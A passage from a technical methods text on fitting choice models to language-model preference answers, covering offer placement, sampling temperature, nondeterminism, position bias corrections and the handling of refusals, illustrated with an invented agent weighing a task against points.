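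Shrinkage can also reduce the error of estimates that do exist. Ragain and colleagues first find the maximum-likelihood strengths, then pull them towards a common mean. In the simplest case, an estimate with sampling variance v moves a fraction v/(v + a) of the way to the mean, where a is the variance of the true values. If v is 1 and a is 3, an estimate 2 units above the mean moves to 1.5. In survey and sports data, their adjusted estimates predicted new comparisons better than the originals. But this procedure starts from a maximum-likelihood fit, so when no such fit exists, the penalty or prior has to be part of the fit itself.

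### Where to place the offers

The best offers for locating the indifference point are close to it, while estimating the noise scale requires some distance. If a researcher divides N answers equally between two offers at a distance d on either side of the indifference point, the standard error of that point is approximately

s/√(N·p(1 − p)),

where s is the noise scale and p is the choice probability at either offer. Dividing this by d gives the relative standard error of the noise scale. The table shows the results for the agent with 50 answers at each offer:

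| Offers | Choice probabilities | Standard error of the indifference point | Relative standard error of the noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 2.1 points | 41% |
| 40 and 60 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 2.3 points | 23% |
| 35 and 65 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 2.6 points | 17% |
| 30 and 70 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 3.1 points | 15% |
| 10 and 90 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 7.5 points | 19% |

Offers of 35 and 65 are close to the standard compromise, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the intercept and slope. The 19% in the last row is misleading because there is a 64% chance that the answers to at least one offer will be unanimous and the slope estimate will diverge.

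The researcher does not know the indifference point beforehand, and a poor guess makes the estimate less precise. Offers of 60 and 80 would give a standard error of 5.8 points, because the program would have to extrapolate to 50. Buchanan and Foster therefore recommend two rounds, the first covering a wide range of menus and the second concentrating the remaining queries near the estimated indifference point. They did not do this themselves, but repeated each estimation menu equally often to keep the models comparable. For the agent, the first round could use a few answers at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points, and the second could put most of the remaining answers near 35 and 65.

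With exact token probabilities, two offers are enough to determine both coefficients of a logit curve. The researcher can use more offers to test whether the log-odds rise in a straight line.

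## What sampling temperature does to the fitted curve

When the answer is a single token, temperature changes how steep the choice curve is and leaves its midpoint alone. The decoder divides every token score by T, so the log-odds of the invented agent taking x points become

(x − 50)/(10T).

The noise scale is therefore 10T. The indifference point stays at 50, because log-odds of zero remain zero whatever number divides them.

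| Temperature | Intercept | Slope per point | Noise scale | Indifference point | Share taking 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 50 | 0.62 |

All three rows describe one agent with one set of token scores. An analyst who compared the noise scales without checking the temperature would conclude that the agent had become four times as noisy. Temperature does not change the ratios of coefficients. The intercept divided by the slope is −50 in every row, and the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster estimate is also such a ratio.

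### Putting noise scales on a common footing

Dividing the noise scale by T gives 10 in every row, which makes the estimates comparable. This works only if all the noise comes from the decoder. Suppose the researcher pools answers to 100 descriptions of the task whose switching points vary with a scale of 10, as in the earlier example. Temperature doesn't affect this variation between descriptions. The pooled noise scale is about 12, 15 and 23 at T = 0.5, 1 and 2. Dividing by T would turn these into 23, 15 and 12, making the agent look noisiest at the lowest temperature.

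The midpoint can also move a little if several tokens stand for one answer, because temperature acts on each token's probability before the researcher adds them up. In the earlier table of next-token probabilities, "B" had variants with probabilities 0.50 and 0.16, and "A" had variants with 0.23 and 0.01. If each extra point raises both "B" variants equally, the midpoint is 51.8 at T = 0.5, 49.9 at T = 1 and 47.1 at T = 2.

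High temperatures also produce more unusable answers. Buchanan and Foster note that as T rises, the probability of naming an option on the menu moves towards the menu's share of the whole vocabulary, which is tiny. In the same example, tokens other than the labels had 0.10 of the probability. If 1,000 tokens shared it equally, the agent would name an option in only 14% of its answers at T = 2. The researcher would then need more than six times as many calls as at T = 1 to get the same number of usable answers.

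### A model that reasons before it answers

With a reasoning model, temperature also changes which traces it writes before it answers. Suppose that at T = 1 the agent's reasoning leads it to a threshold of 40 points with probability 0.8 and to a threshold of 80 points with probability 0.2. Within each trace, the final answer follows a logit curve with a noise scale of 10. Suppose also that a single token decides which way the trace goes. The overall indifference point at any temperature then follows in four steps:

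1. At T = 1, the odds of the 40-point trace are 4 to 1. Temperature raises these odds to the power 1/T, which gives 16 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2 to 1 at T = 2.
2. The probability a of the 40-point trace is therefore 0.94, 0.80 or 0.67.
3. Within each trace the noise scale is 10T, so the overall probability of taking x points is

   P(x) = a/(1 + exp(−(x − 40)/(10T))) + (1 − a)/(1 + exp(−(x − 80)/(10T))).

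4. Set P(x) to one half and solve for x numerically.

At T = 1, the solution is 44.8 points. At that offer, the agent takes the points after 62% of the 40-point traces and 3% of the 80-point traces, so its overall probability of taking them is 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.50.

| Temperature | Share of 40-point traces | Overall indifference point | Share taking 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 40.6 | 0.93 |
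| 1 | 0.80 | 44.8 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 52.4 | 0.58 |

The indifference point approaches 40 as the temperature falls towards zero, and 60 as the temperature rises without limit. The agent's apparent valuation of the task and any ratio of coefficients fitted to its answers therefore depend on a decoding setting.

Part of the shift would remain even if temperature did not change the traces. If the share of 40-point traces stayed at 0.80 and only the final token's sampling temperature changed, the indifference point would be 42.6 at T = 0.5 and 46.9 at T = 2. Averaging curves with different thresholds is enough to cause this shift, unless the thresholds are symmetric around the midpoint.

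The calculation depends on how the reasoning unfolds, because the decoder rescales the probabilities for each token separately, not the probability of the whole trace. Suppose half of the traces have an opening that always leads to the 40-point threshold, and the other half have one that leads to the 80-point threshold with probability 0.4. At T = 1 the overall probability of the 80-point threshold is again 0.2. At T = 0.5 it is 0.15 instead of 0.06, because halving the temperature leaves an even choice between two openings unchanged. The indifference point is then 41.8 instead of 40.6. Knowing how often each conclusion occurs is therefore not enough to correct an estimate from one temperature to another.

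*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a shift of this kind in a simulated market share for Pampers diapers. It compared sampled choices with the probability of the token that reveals the choice. At T = 1, the two measures had nearly the same average over 1,000 runs. Above 1, both moved towards an even split, and the sampled choices moved further. The invented agent shows the same pattern. At 60 points and T = 2, it takes the points in 58% of sampled answers, while the answer-token probabilities average 63% if read before division by T. The higher temperature affects the sampled answers through both the trace and the final token, but affects these probabilities only through the trace.

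It is less clear how much real models' conclusions vary between traces. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long answers to each question at T = 0.9, inferred a ranking of values from each answer, and correlated the rankings. The rankings agreed more in models after alignment training, and more for everyday dilemmas than for questions about politics or technology. Agreement was low for one model, olmo-7b. A researcher could run the same check before fitting a curve, because the simple one-token result applies again if all the traces reach about the same threshold.

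### Truncation

At T = 1, a top-p cutoff of 0.9 makes the agent's answers unanimous for offers below about 28 points and above about 72. At these two offers, the log-odds reach ln 9, or about 2.2, in magnitude.

If the decoder applies the temperature before the cutoff, the range of mixed answers is 50 ± 22T. At T = 0.5, it shrinks to between 39 and 61 points. Offers of 35 and 65 points, which worked well for this agent at T = 1, would then both get unanimous answers, and the slope would have no finite estimate. At T = 2, the range runs from 6 to 94, and the cutoff hardly matters. If the decoder applies the cutoff first, as some do, the range stays at 28 to 72 at every temperature. A researcher therefore needs to know the temperature, the cutoff and the order in which the decoder applies them.

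The cutoff barely moves the indifference point, even when the offers are badly centered. For example, with offers from 40 to 90 points in steps of 10, a logit fitted to a large sample at T = 1 gives an indifference point of 49.9 and a noise scale of 8.6.

Reasoning again makes the distortion worse. At T = 0.5 the 80-point trace has a probability of 0.06, so top-p sampling at 0.9 removes it. The agent's choices then show no sign of the 80-point threshold, and its indifference point is exactly 40.

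### Temperature zero

At T = 0, the curve becomes a step at 50 points, so the agent's answers show only which option scores higher, not by how much. A slope fitted to these answers comes from differences between menus, as in the hotel experiment.

Sampling at T = 0 is efficient for researchers who only want the indifference point. Seven questions, each halving the interval, narrow a range of 0 to 100 points to less than 1 point, whereas a hundred answers at 35 and 65 points under T = 1 leave a standard error of 2.6. But the step's location applies only to one wording and one order of the options. It can also differ from the indifference point at T = 1. In the reasoning example, the step is at 40 points, while the agent at T = 1 is indifferent at 44.8. To predict how the agent will behave in use, researchers should measure it at the temperature it will run at.

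### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Hosted models do not always return the same answer at temperature zero. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

Rounding causes variation only when the order of the additions changes. Hydari and Iqbal summarize a 2025 argument from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the low-level programs doing the arithmetic change this order with the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together to save time. Batch size depends on who else is using the service, so the same request can get different scores on different occasions even if the computation is fully deterministic for a given batch. Fixing the seed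 of the random number generator does not help, because the variation arises before any random draw. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences then pass from layer to layer and from one generated token to the next.

A difference in the last digits can change the output only when two tokens have almost equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) uses this to explain why the same prompt can produce different text when run alone and in a batch. Suppose the batch changes the agent's score gap by at most 0.02. The gap grows by 0.1 per point, so only offers within 0.2 points of 50 could get different answers on different calls, and the step stays almost perfectly sharp for one-token answers.

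When a model reasons before answering, one changed token can lead the trace to a different conclusion. If the 40-point and 80-point traces split at a token where the top two candidates are nearly tied, the answer to any offer between 40 and 80 can change from call to call. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which batch size, the number and type of processors, and numerical precision all changed the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models that always took the most probable token.

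Variation between calls at temperature zero is a poor substitute for sampling noise. Its size depends on the server's load and hardware, and simultaneous calls may share the same conditions, so a researcher cannot treat them as independent draws. If the agent takes the points in 97 of 100 such calls, the 3 exceptions show that some token was close to a tie, possibly early in the trace, but they do not estimate the agent's choice probability at any positive temperature.

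Numerical variation also affects experiments at temperatures above zero, where *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines it in the token probabilities themselves. A researcher who reads choice probabilities from a hosted service can repeat a few calls to see how many decimal places are stable. With an open-weight model, the researcher can hold the hardware and batch size fixed, or use arithmetic routines that give the same result for any batch. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, widely used serving software has begun to adopt such routines.

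### Tests on real models

Mazeika and colleagues estimated mean utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures. For each model, the correlation between the means at any two temperatures was above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per prompt made more difference than the temperature did.

This check supports using T = 1 to rank outcomes, but it provides little information about the noise. It covered only the means, although the fit also gives each outcome a standard deviation. Correlation is also unaffected by rescaling, so if halving the temperature doubled every fitted mean, the correlation between the old and new means would be exactly 1. If the fitting program held the spread of the means fixed instead, the standard deviations would roughly halve, which the check would not have measured.

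The softmax formula also predicts the high correlations. Both models answered with a single letter, so temperature changed only the scale. The test would have been more informative with reasoning switched on, because temperature could then have changed the means too.

Newer tests cover more models but still mostly compare rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 (70B) compare 15 countries on six traits in five contexts, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The rankings at lower temperatures had an average correlation of at least 0.976 with those at T = 1, and countries moved by an average of at most about half a place. But 25 to 31 of 60 comparisons between contexts were statistically significant at lower temperatures, compared with 22 at T = 1. Less noisy choices would produce this increase even if the model's preferences were unchanged, because the same gap in token scores gives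 a larger gap in choice shares. Counts of significant effects, like noise scales, are therefore not comparable between temperatures.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature zero with vendors' recommended settings. None of its eleven models changed significantly, and their ranking stayed almost the same. Switching on reasoning changed between 3% and 10% of a model's choices. A stable ranking of models is easier to achieve than a stable curve for each model, so the ranking result is reassuring mainly for people comparing models.

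In two other studies, changing the decoder settings barely affected the spread of the answers. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) lowered the temperature to 0.2 and, separately, top-p to 0.2. Neither change significantly affected how often the simulated preferences differed from real people's, and the answers remained almost as spread out as they could be. A top-p threshold of 0.2 keeps only the top token whenever that token has more than a fifth of the probability, so most of that spread is unlikely to come from the final random draw. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) ran 600 calls at ten temperatures. Between T = 0.1 and T = 0.6, the probability of the most popular choice went from 0.176 to 0.175, whereas a softmax over single tokens would have flattened sharply. The language model probably writes the variety into its text. If so, the fitted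 noise describes how the model represents a population and has no simple relation to T.

*PriceBench* (2026), in which language models book travel for a user, comes closest to the test needed because it refitted a choice model at a second temperature. Its main results come from temperature zero. It repeated the binary choices at T = 0.7, with a top-p threshold of 0.95, for seven models, five of which had mostly chosen by an option's position in the list. Four of those five still did, while the fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, now responded slightly to price. The refitted model explained little of Qwen3 0.6B's choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.031, compared with 0.114 and 0.280 for the two models that had not mostly chosen by position. *PriceBench* concludes that sampling added noise to the models' tendency to choose by position and did not uncover any preferences.

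The other two models kept the signs of their coefficients, but the price coefficient of Gemma 3 (4B) grew. *PriceBench* describes this as a change in scale, not direction. The increase is odd, since extra randomness in the answers should make a fitted coefficient smaller. It could be due to estimation error, the cutoff, or an interaction with option order. Whatever the cause, the refit shows that a price coefficient can change in size without changing sign, which leaves conclusions that rest only on the sign unaffected.

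### Interfaces that fix the temperature

Many researchers can no longer run these tests on the newest closed models. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the same restriction applies to Claude Opus 5 and still applies to Fable 5.1. These settings can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The notes imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the portfolio experiment, still accepts them.

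For OpenAI's models, the available evidence comes from users. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports, quoting an error message, that the model supports only the default temperature of 1. According to a table users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

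Some newer models also rule out the one-token case. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users cannot switch off the model's thinking, and that by default the interface returns the thinking blocks without their text. A researcher then sees only the mixture over traces. In the invented example, the researcher would observe an indifference point of 44.8 and could not tell that it combines thresholds of 40 and 80. That figure still fairly describes the agent's behavior at its only available setting, but it can't be compared with a one-token estimate from an older model.

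An ignored temperature setting is more dangerous than a rejected one because the user gets no warning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who requested temperature zero would therefore get ordinary sampled answers. Twenty calls with a menu known to get mixed answers are usually enough to detect this. At an offer of 60 points, the one-token agent would take the points every time at T = 0, but at T = 1 the chance that it would take them in all 20 calls is only 0.2%.

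## What option order and labels do to the fitted curve

Temperature leaves the midpoint of a one-token choice curve alone, but the order of the options can move it a long way. Many language models favor a label or a place in the list whatever option stands there, a tendency called position bias. The simplest model of it adds a constant, the position premium b, to the log-odds of the first-listed option. If b is 3 for the invented agent, its log-odds of taking x points are

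(x − 50)/10 + 3 with the points first, and (x − 50)/10 − 3 with the task first.

This agent favors whichever option is listed first by the equivalent of 30 points. A researcher who always lists the points first would therefore estimate an indifference point of 20, and one who always lists the task first would estimate 80. Both would find the correct noise scale of 10, and both curves would fit perfectly, so neither researcher could detect the error from the fit.

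Randomizing the order helps only if the two orders appear equally often. If the points come first in 60% of the prompts and the analyst ignores order, the overall share crosses one half at about 36 points.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

With equal numbers of answers in each order, the analyst can average the two choice probabilities or average their log-odds. At 60 points the true log-odds are 1, and the two corrections give very different results:

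| Offer | P(points), points first | P(points), task first | Average probability | Log-odds of that average | Average of the log-odds | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.37 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 70 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.98 |

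Averaging log-odds across the two orders recovers the true curve because the premium is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Averaging probabilities keeps the indifference point at 50 but flattens the curve around it. Near the midpoint, this flattening multiplies the noise scale by (2 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ)/4, which is 1.3 for a premium of 1 and 5.5 for a premium of 3. With a premium of 3, a logit fitted to the averaged probabilities at offers from 10 to 90 points, in steps of 10, gives a noise scale of 26 points instead of 10.

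The distortion is also uneven. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of texts, that no single set of utilities generally fits order-averaged probabilities. If three options have true utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the premium is 3, averaging preserves their ranking but distorts the distances between them. The averaged log-odds are 0.20 for each neighboring pair and 0.54 for the outer pair, but in a logit model the outer gap must equal the sum of the two inner ones, 0.41.

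Averaging log-odds is harder with sampled answers. At 60 points, with the points listed first, the agent takes the points every time in about 70% of samples of 20 answers, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Fitting one logit to all the answers, with a term for order, is safer.

Some researchers instead keep only the comparisons that come out the same way in both orders. If the agent gives one sampled answer per order at 60 points, it takes the points both times with probability 0.117 and the task both times with probability 0.016. It therefore takes the points in 88% of the consistent pairs, which is log-odds of 2. Keeping only these pairs multiplies the odds for the two orders, which cancels the premium but also doubles the true log-odds. Halving the result gives the correct value of 1, but the method discards 87% of the pairs.

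The choice of correction can change a finding considerably. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines how often language models choose text written by a language model. When Llama 3.1 (70B) judged its own product descriptions, the order of the options decided 72% of the comparisons. The model chose the model-written text in 63% of all trials and in 83% of the comparisons that content decided. The 63% figure probably understates the preference, and the 83% figure leaves out the closer comparisons.

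All of this assumes that the premium is constant in log-odds. *BayesBench* (2026) instead assumes that each position adds a fixed amount to the probability, which would make averaging probabilities exactly right. That assumption can hold only for small biases. At 60 points, the agent's two probabilities are each 0.43 from their average, and adding 0.43 to any true probability above 0.57 would give a result above 1.

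For longer lists, *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rotates the options so that each appears in every position once, then averages each option's log-probabilities. If each position adds a constant to the log-probability of the option placed there, every option receives the same total and the bias cancels exactly. In tests of eleven models on two 20-option tasks, reversing the list changed the answer on about 33% of items before the correction and on 14% and 18% after it. An exactly additive bias would have left no changes, so the additive model is only an approximation. One possible reason is that rotation leaves most options next to the same neighbors.

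### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias directly by offering each portfolio against itself. Any gap between the labels must then come from the label or its place. Their reflexivity index is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)|/(P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always picks the same label. A premium of 3 gives 0.095. Nine of the twelve models score below that, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.000. Only Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (8B) come close to an even split, with scores of about 0.8.

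Buchanan and Foster correct their other results by taking half the difference between the score gaps in the two orders, which is equivalent to the log-odds average. They correct each menu separately, so the premium may differ between menus as long as it is the same in both orders of any one menu.

The premium does differ. The index gives a lower bound on the average size of the premium for identical portfolios, which can be compared with the average premium on the menus used for estimation:

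| Model | Reflexivity index | Premium on identical portfolios, at least | Average premium on estimation menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 10 | −0.57 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 7.7 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

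The last column averages positive and negative premiums, so some of the difference may come from cancellation. Even so, a premium of at least 10 for Gemma 4 on identical portfolios is hard to reconcile with an average of −0.57 elsewhere.

The paper's main text says that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, and that the bias therefore has no economic consequence. An appendix contradicts this. It reports how often the seven open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of menus that traded return against risk, and in 42% of menus whose two portfolios had about equal fitted utility.

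### Whether "always A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues average answers over both option orders before fitting their Thurstonian model. They argue that order effects are a strategy for expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" in both orders. It takes the money in both orders if the sum rises to $10,000, and the car in both if the sum falls to $1,000. On this reading, GPT-4o has clear preferences at $1,000 and $10,000 but no strong opinion at $3,000, so an even split is the right way to record its answers to the $3,000 question.

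In support of this, they report that across a wide range of language models, utilities fitted to order-averaged answers predicted held-out choices much more accurately than utilities fitted without averaging. They also report that, across pairs, GPT-4o's uncertain answers consistently lean towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's towards "B", and that order effects are rarer in larger models.

A fixed premium that decides only close choices would produce all of these results. With a premium of 3, the invented agent is more likely to choose whichever option comes first when the offer is between 20 and 80 points. Above 80 it is more likely to choose the points, and below 20 the task. This is the money-or-car pattern, although the agent is indifferent only at 50. Averaging would improve the fit because it removes a constant that the Thurstonian model has no term for, whether or not that constant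 means anything. The agent would lean toward the same position in every pair, and larger models would show this lean less often if their utility gaps were larger.

The two accounts predict different log-odds for "A" inside the "always A" range. Suppose the researcher offers the agent 30, 50 and 70 points. Under a fixed premium, the log-odds of "A" are 1, 3 and 5 with the points first, and 5, 3 and 1 with the task first. "A" is the most likely answer all six times, but its log-odds still change with the value of the offer. If "A" marked indifference, the log-odds would stay about the same across the three offers.

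The appropriate correction depends on whether the scores are flat or track value. If they are flat, an even split is correct for the whole range, and both probability averaging and log-odds averaging produce it. If they track value, probability averaging hides a preference that the model would show in 73% of its answers at 60 points if there were no premium.

The portfolio experiment offers some evidence on each side. On the menus with about equal fitted utility, the position-corrected log-odds still averaged 1.8 in absolute size, which suggests that the scores still separate options that are close in utility. But this average includes the 58% of menus where content decided the choice, and an average of absolute values would be above zero even if the gaps were unrelated to value. The much larger premiums on identical portfolios count against a strictly fixed premium and fit the idea that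 models fall back on a default label when they find no difference. But a default for identical options would not show that GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and a car. Reading the scores for a series of sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would test that directly.

### Estimating the premium as part of the fit

A fit can estimate the premium alongside the utilities. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the idea goes back to Davidson and Beaver, who added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. In the version that Cai and colleagues use, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

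sᵢ − sⱼ + ab,

where s is an option's utility, b is the premium, and a is 1 if option i comes first and −1 if it comes second. This is the invented agent's equation with a separate utility for each option.

The order of the options must vary enough in the data to separate the premium b from the utilities. One pair shown in both orders is enough if the comparisons connect all the options. A loop of comparisons can also work. If option 1 comes first against option 2, option 2 first against option 3, and option 3 first against option 1, the utility differences cancel, leaving three times the premium. A researcher who only compares the task with points, and always lists the points first, cannot tell a premium of 3 from a task worth 30 points less.

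*BioDisco* (2025) calls the premium a "home advantage", as in models of sports results. Its language-model judge compared scientific hypotheses on novelty, verifiability, relevance and significance. The premium for the first hypothesis was statistically significant only for novelty and verifiability, so one judge may need a separate premium for each criterion. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a shared premium plus a deviation for each judge.

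A bias term can also account for wording that favours one option. In an online post, a researcher who signs as Tim ranked 3,302 values from questions that each pitted two values against each other, and added a bias term because the questions nudge the model towards one of them.

A single order term can be close to zero even when order changes many answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a hosted service that returns a probability for each option, on pairs of statements in both orders. Jev favored the second statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in one study, and its average bias was only 0.003 in another. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs, respectively, compared with 1.4% when the same request was repeated. In the second study, the flips evidently went both ways and cancelled out. An order term would have been close to zero in that study, but comparing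 the two orders of each pair reveals the problem.

*PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, randomizes the order of two persuaders. Of the 15 models tested, 12 chose the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. The balanced totals rule out a large, consistent lean in the 12 models, but those models could still favor the first persuader on some questions and the second on others.

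### Labels, places and wording

In most experiments option A also comes first, so swapping the options cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the place. Doing so takes four prompts, with each option in each place under each label. Suppose the agent's premium of 3 consists of 2 for the letter "A" and 1 for first place. At 60 points, the log-odds of taking the points are then:

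| | Points labeled "A" | Points labeled "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Points first | 4 | 0 |
| Points second | 2 | −2 |

The average is 1, as it should be. Half the difference between the column averages gives the label premium of 2, and half the difference between the row averages gives the place premium of 1.

Researchers disagree about whether an option's label or its position matters more. *GYROval* cites one study in which the label mattered more, another in which 43 models favored "A" even with randomized order, and others that found a preference for later options. It concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not, and that varying the order is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. Buchanan and Foster used randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results, which suggests that the letter "A" is not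 the main cause of the bias in their experiment. Mazeika and colleagues found highly correlated utilities with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", but they averaged over both orders, which would have largely canceled out any constant preference for a label.

Rewording the prompt can change the premium as much as switching models does. Buchanan and Foster tested identical portfolios under three wordings. Ministral's reflexivity index rose from 0.09 to 0.72 with the more compact prompt, Gemma 2's fell from 0.80 to 0.17 with neutral synonyms, and Gemma 4's stayed at zero under all three. A premium measured under one wording is therefore a poor correction for data collected under another.

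Reasoning does not reliably remove the bias either. When four models explained their reasoning before choosing, the average premium rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 (8B), from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 (8B), it fell from 0.30 to −1.14. Part of the change reflects steeper choice curves, since the scale κ also rose. Dividing each premium by κ converts it into expected return. For Llama, being listed first offset 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning and 14.4 with it.

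*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models favored the last option when judging which answer people would prefer, but position affected them much less on factual questions. This may be because preference questions contain more close calls. Researchers estimate utilities from preference questions, so low position bias on factual benchmarks is weak evidence that position won't distort a fitted choice curve.

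## Refusals, neutral answers and unparseable output

Presenting the options in both orders corrects for position bias only when the model names an option. A model told to answer "A" or "B" may instead return a refusal, a statement that the options are equal, an "it depends", or an argument cut off by the token limit. Researchers often drop these replies. Doing so can shift the fitted indifference point substantially, and collecting more answers does not reduce the error.

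### What an answer outside the menu can mean

| Reply from the invented agent | Cause | What it reveals about value |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't make this choice." | Refusal | Possibly nothing, possibly a strong objection to one option |
| "Both are equally good." | Stated indifference | The two utilities are close |
| "It depends on how long the task takes." | Missing information | The value of the task varies with a detail the prompt left out |
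| An argument that stops mid-sentence | Token limit | The agent was probably about to choose |
| "The second one, the 60 points." | The parser looks only for "A" or "B" | The agent did choose |

Researchers should count refusals, neutral answers and unparseable output separately because they need different treatment. If a reply contains a choice that the parser missed, a researcher can recover it by reading the reply. If the token limit cut the reply off before it reached a choice, rerunning the prompt with a higher limit will usually produce one. Rerunning is less useful when the model answers "it depends" and asks for a missing detail, because the prompt still lacks that detail.

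A small change in the offer helps distinguish stated indifference from "it depends". If the agent is indifferent between the task and 50 points, it should lean towards the points at 55. If it gives a neutral reply at 40, 50 and 60 points, yet always takes 60 points over 40, it can't be indifferent in all three cases, because the task would then be worth both 40 points and 60. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might not decide for every pair of outcomes, which would leave "preferential gaps" in its ranking. A Thurstonian model can't represent such a gap. If the researcher records the neutral replies as even splits, the fit will give the task a mean near 50 and a large variance, so the gap will look like noise.

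### When dropping replies is harmless

Suppose the agent would take the points with probability P. It withholds its answer in a share r₁ of the cases where it would have taken the points, and in a share r₀ of the cases where it would have chosen the task. Among the remaining answers, the odds of the points are P(1 − r₁) to (1 − P)(1 − r₀), so

observed log-odds = true log-odds + ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)).

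If the two rates are equal, the last term is zero and dropping the replies only costs data. Otherwise the curve shifts sideways. The total number of missing answers is a poor guide to the size of the shift:

| r₁ | r₀ | Answers missing at 50 points | Indifference point after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5% | 51.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 53.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 56.9 |
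| 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 43.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 73.0 |

The noise scale is 10 in every row, and a logit fits the remaining answers perfectly, so the fit gives no warning.

Take the case where r₁ is 0.5 and r₀ is 0. Training could produce this pattern if it discouraged the agent from openly choosing points over work. The researcher can drop the refusals, count them as choices of the task, or count each one as half a choice for either option:

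| Offer | True share taking the points | Refusals dropped | Counted as the task | Counted as half | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| 70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

If refusals count as choices of the task, the curve levels off at 0.5 without reaching it, and the researcher would conclude that no number of points is enough. Counting each refusal as half a choice of the points gives a ceiling of 0.75 and the same indifference point as dropping refusals, 56.9. These two methods always agree on the indifference point, because both curves cross one half where the agent names the points as often as the task.

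The last column gives bounds that hold whatever the agent would have chosen when it refused. The lower bound counts every refusal as a choice of the task, and the upper bound counts every refusal as a choice of the points. The upper bound crosses one half at 50 points and the lower bound never does, so the indifference point could be anywhere from 50 points up.

Repeating the question until the agent answers does not help. If the attempts are independent, the first usable answer has the same distribution as the answers left after dropping the refusals, so the indifference point is again 56.9. Repeating also hides the refusals unless the researcher records the number of attempts.

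### When refusals depend on the offer

Refusals may also become more common as the offer rises. Suppose r₀ is still 0 and

r₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 60)/10)),

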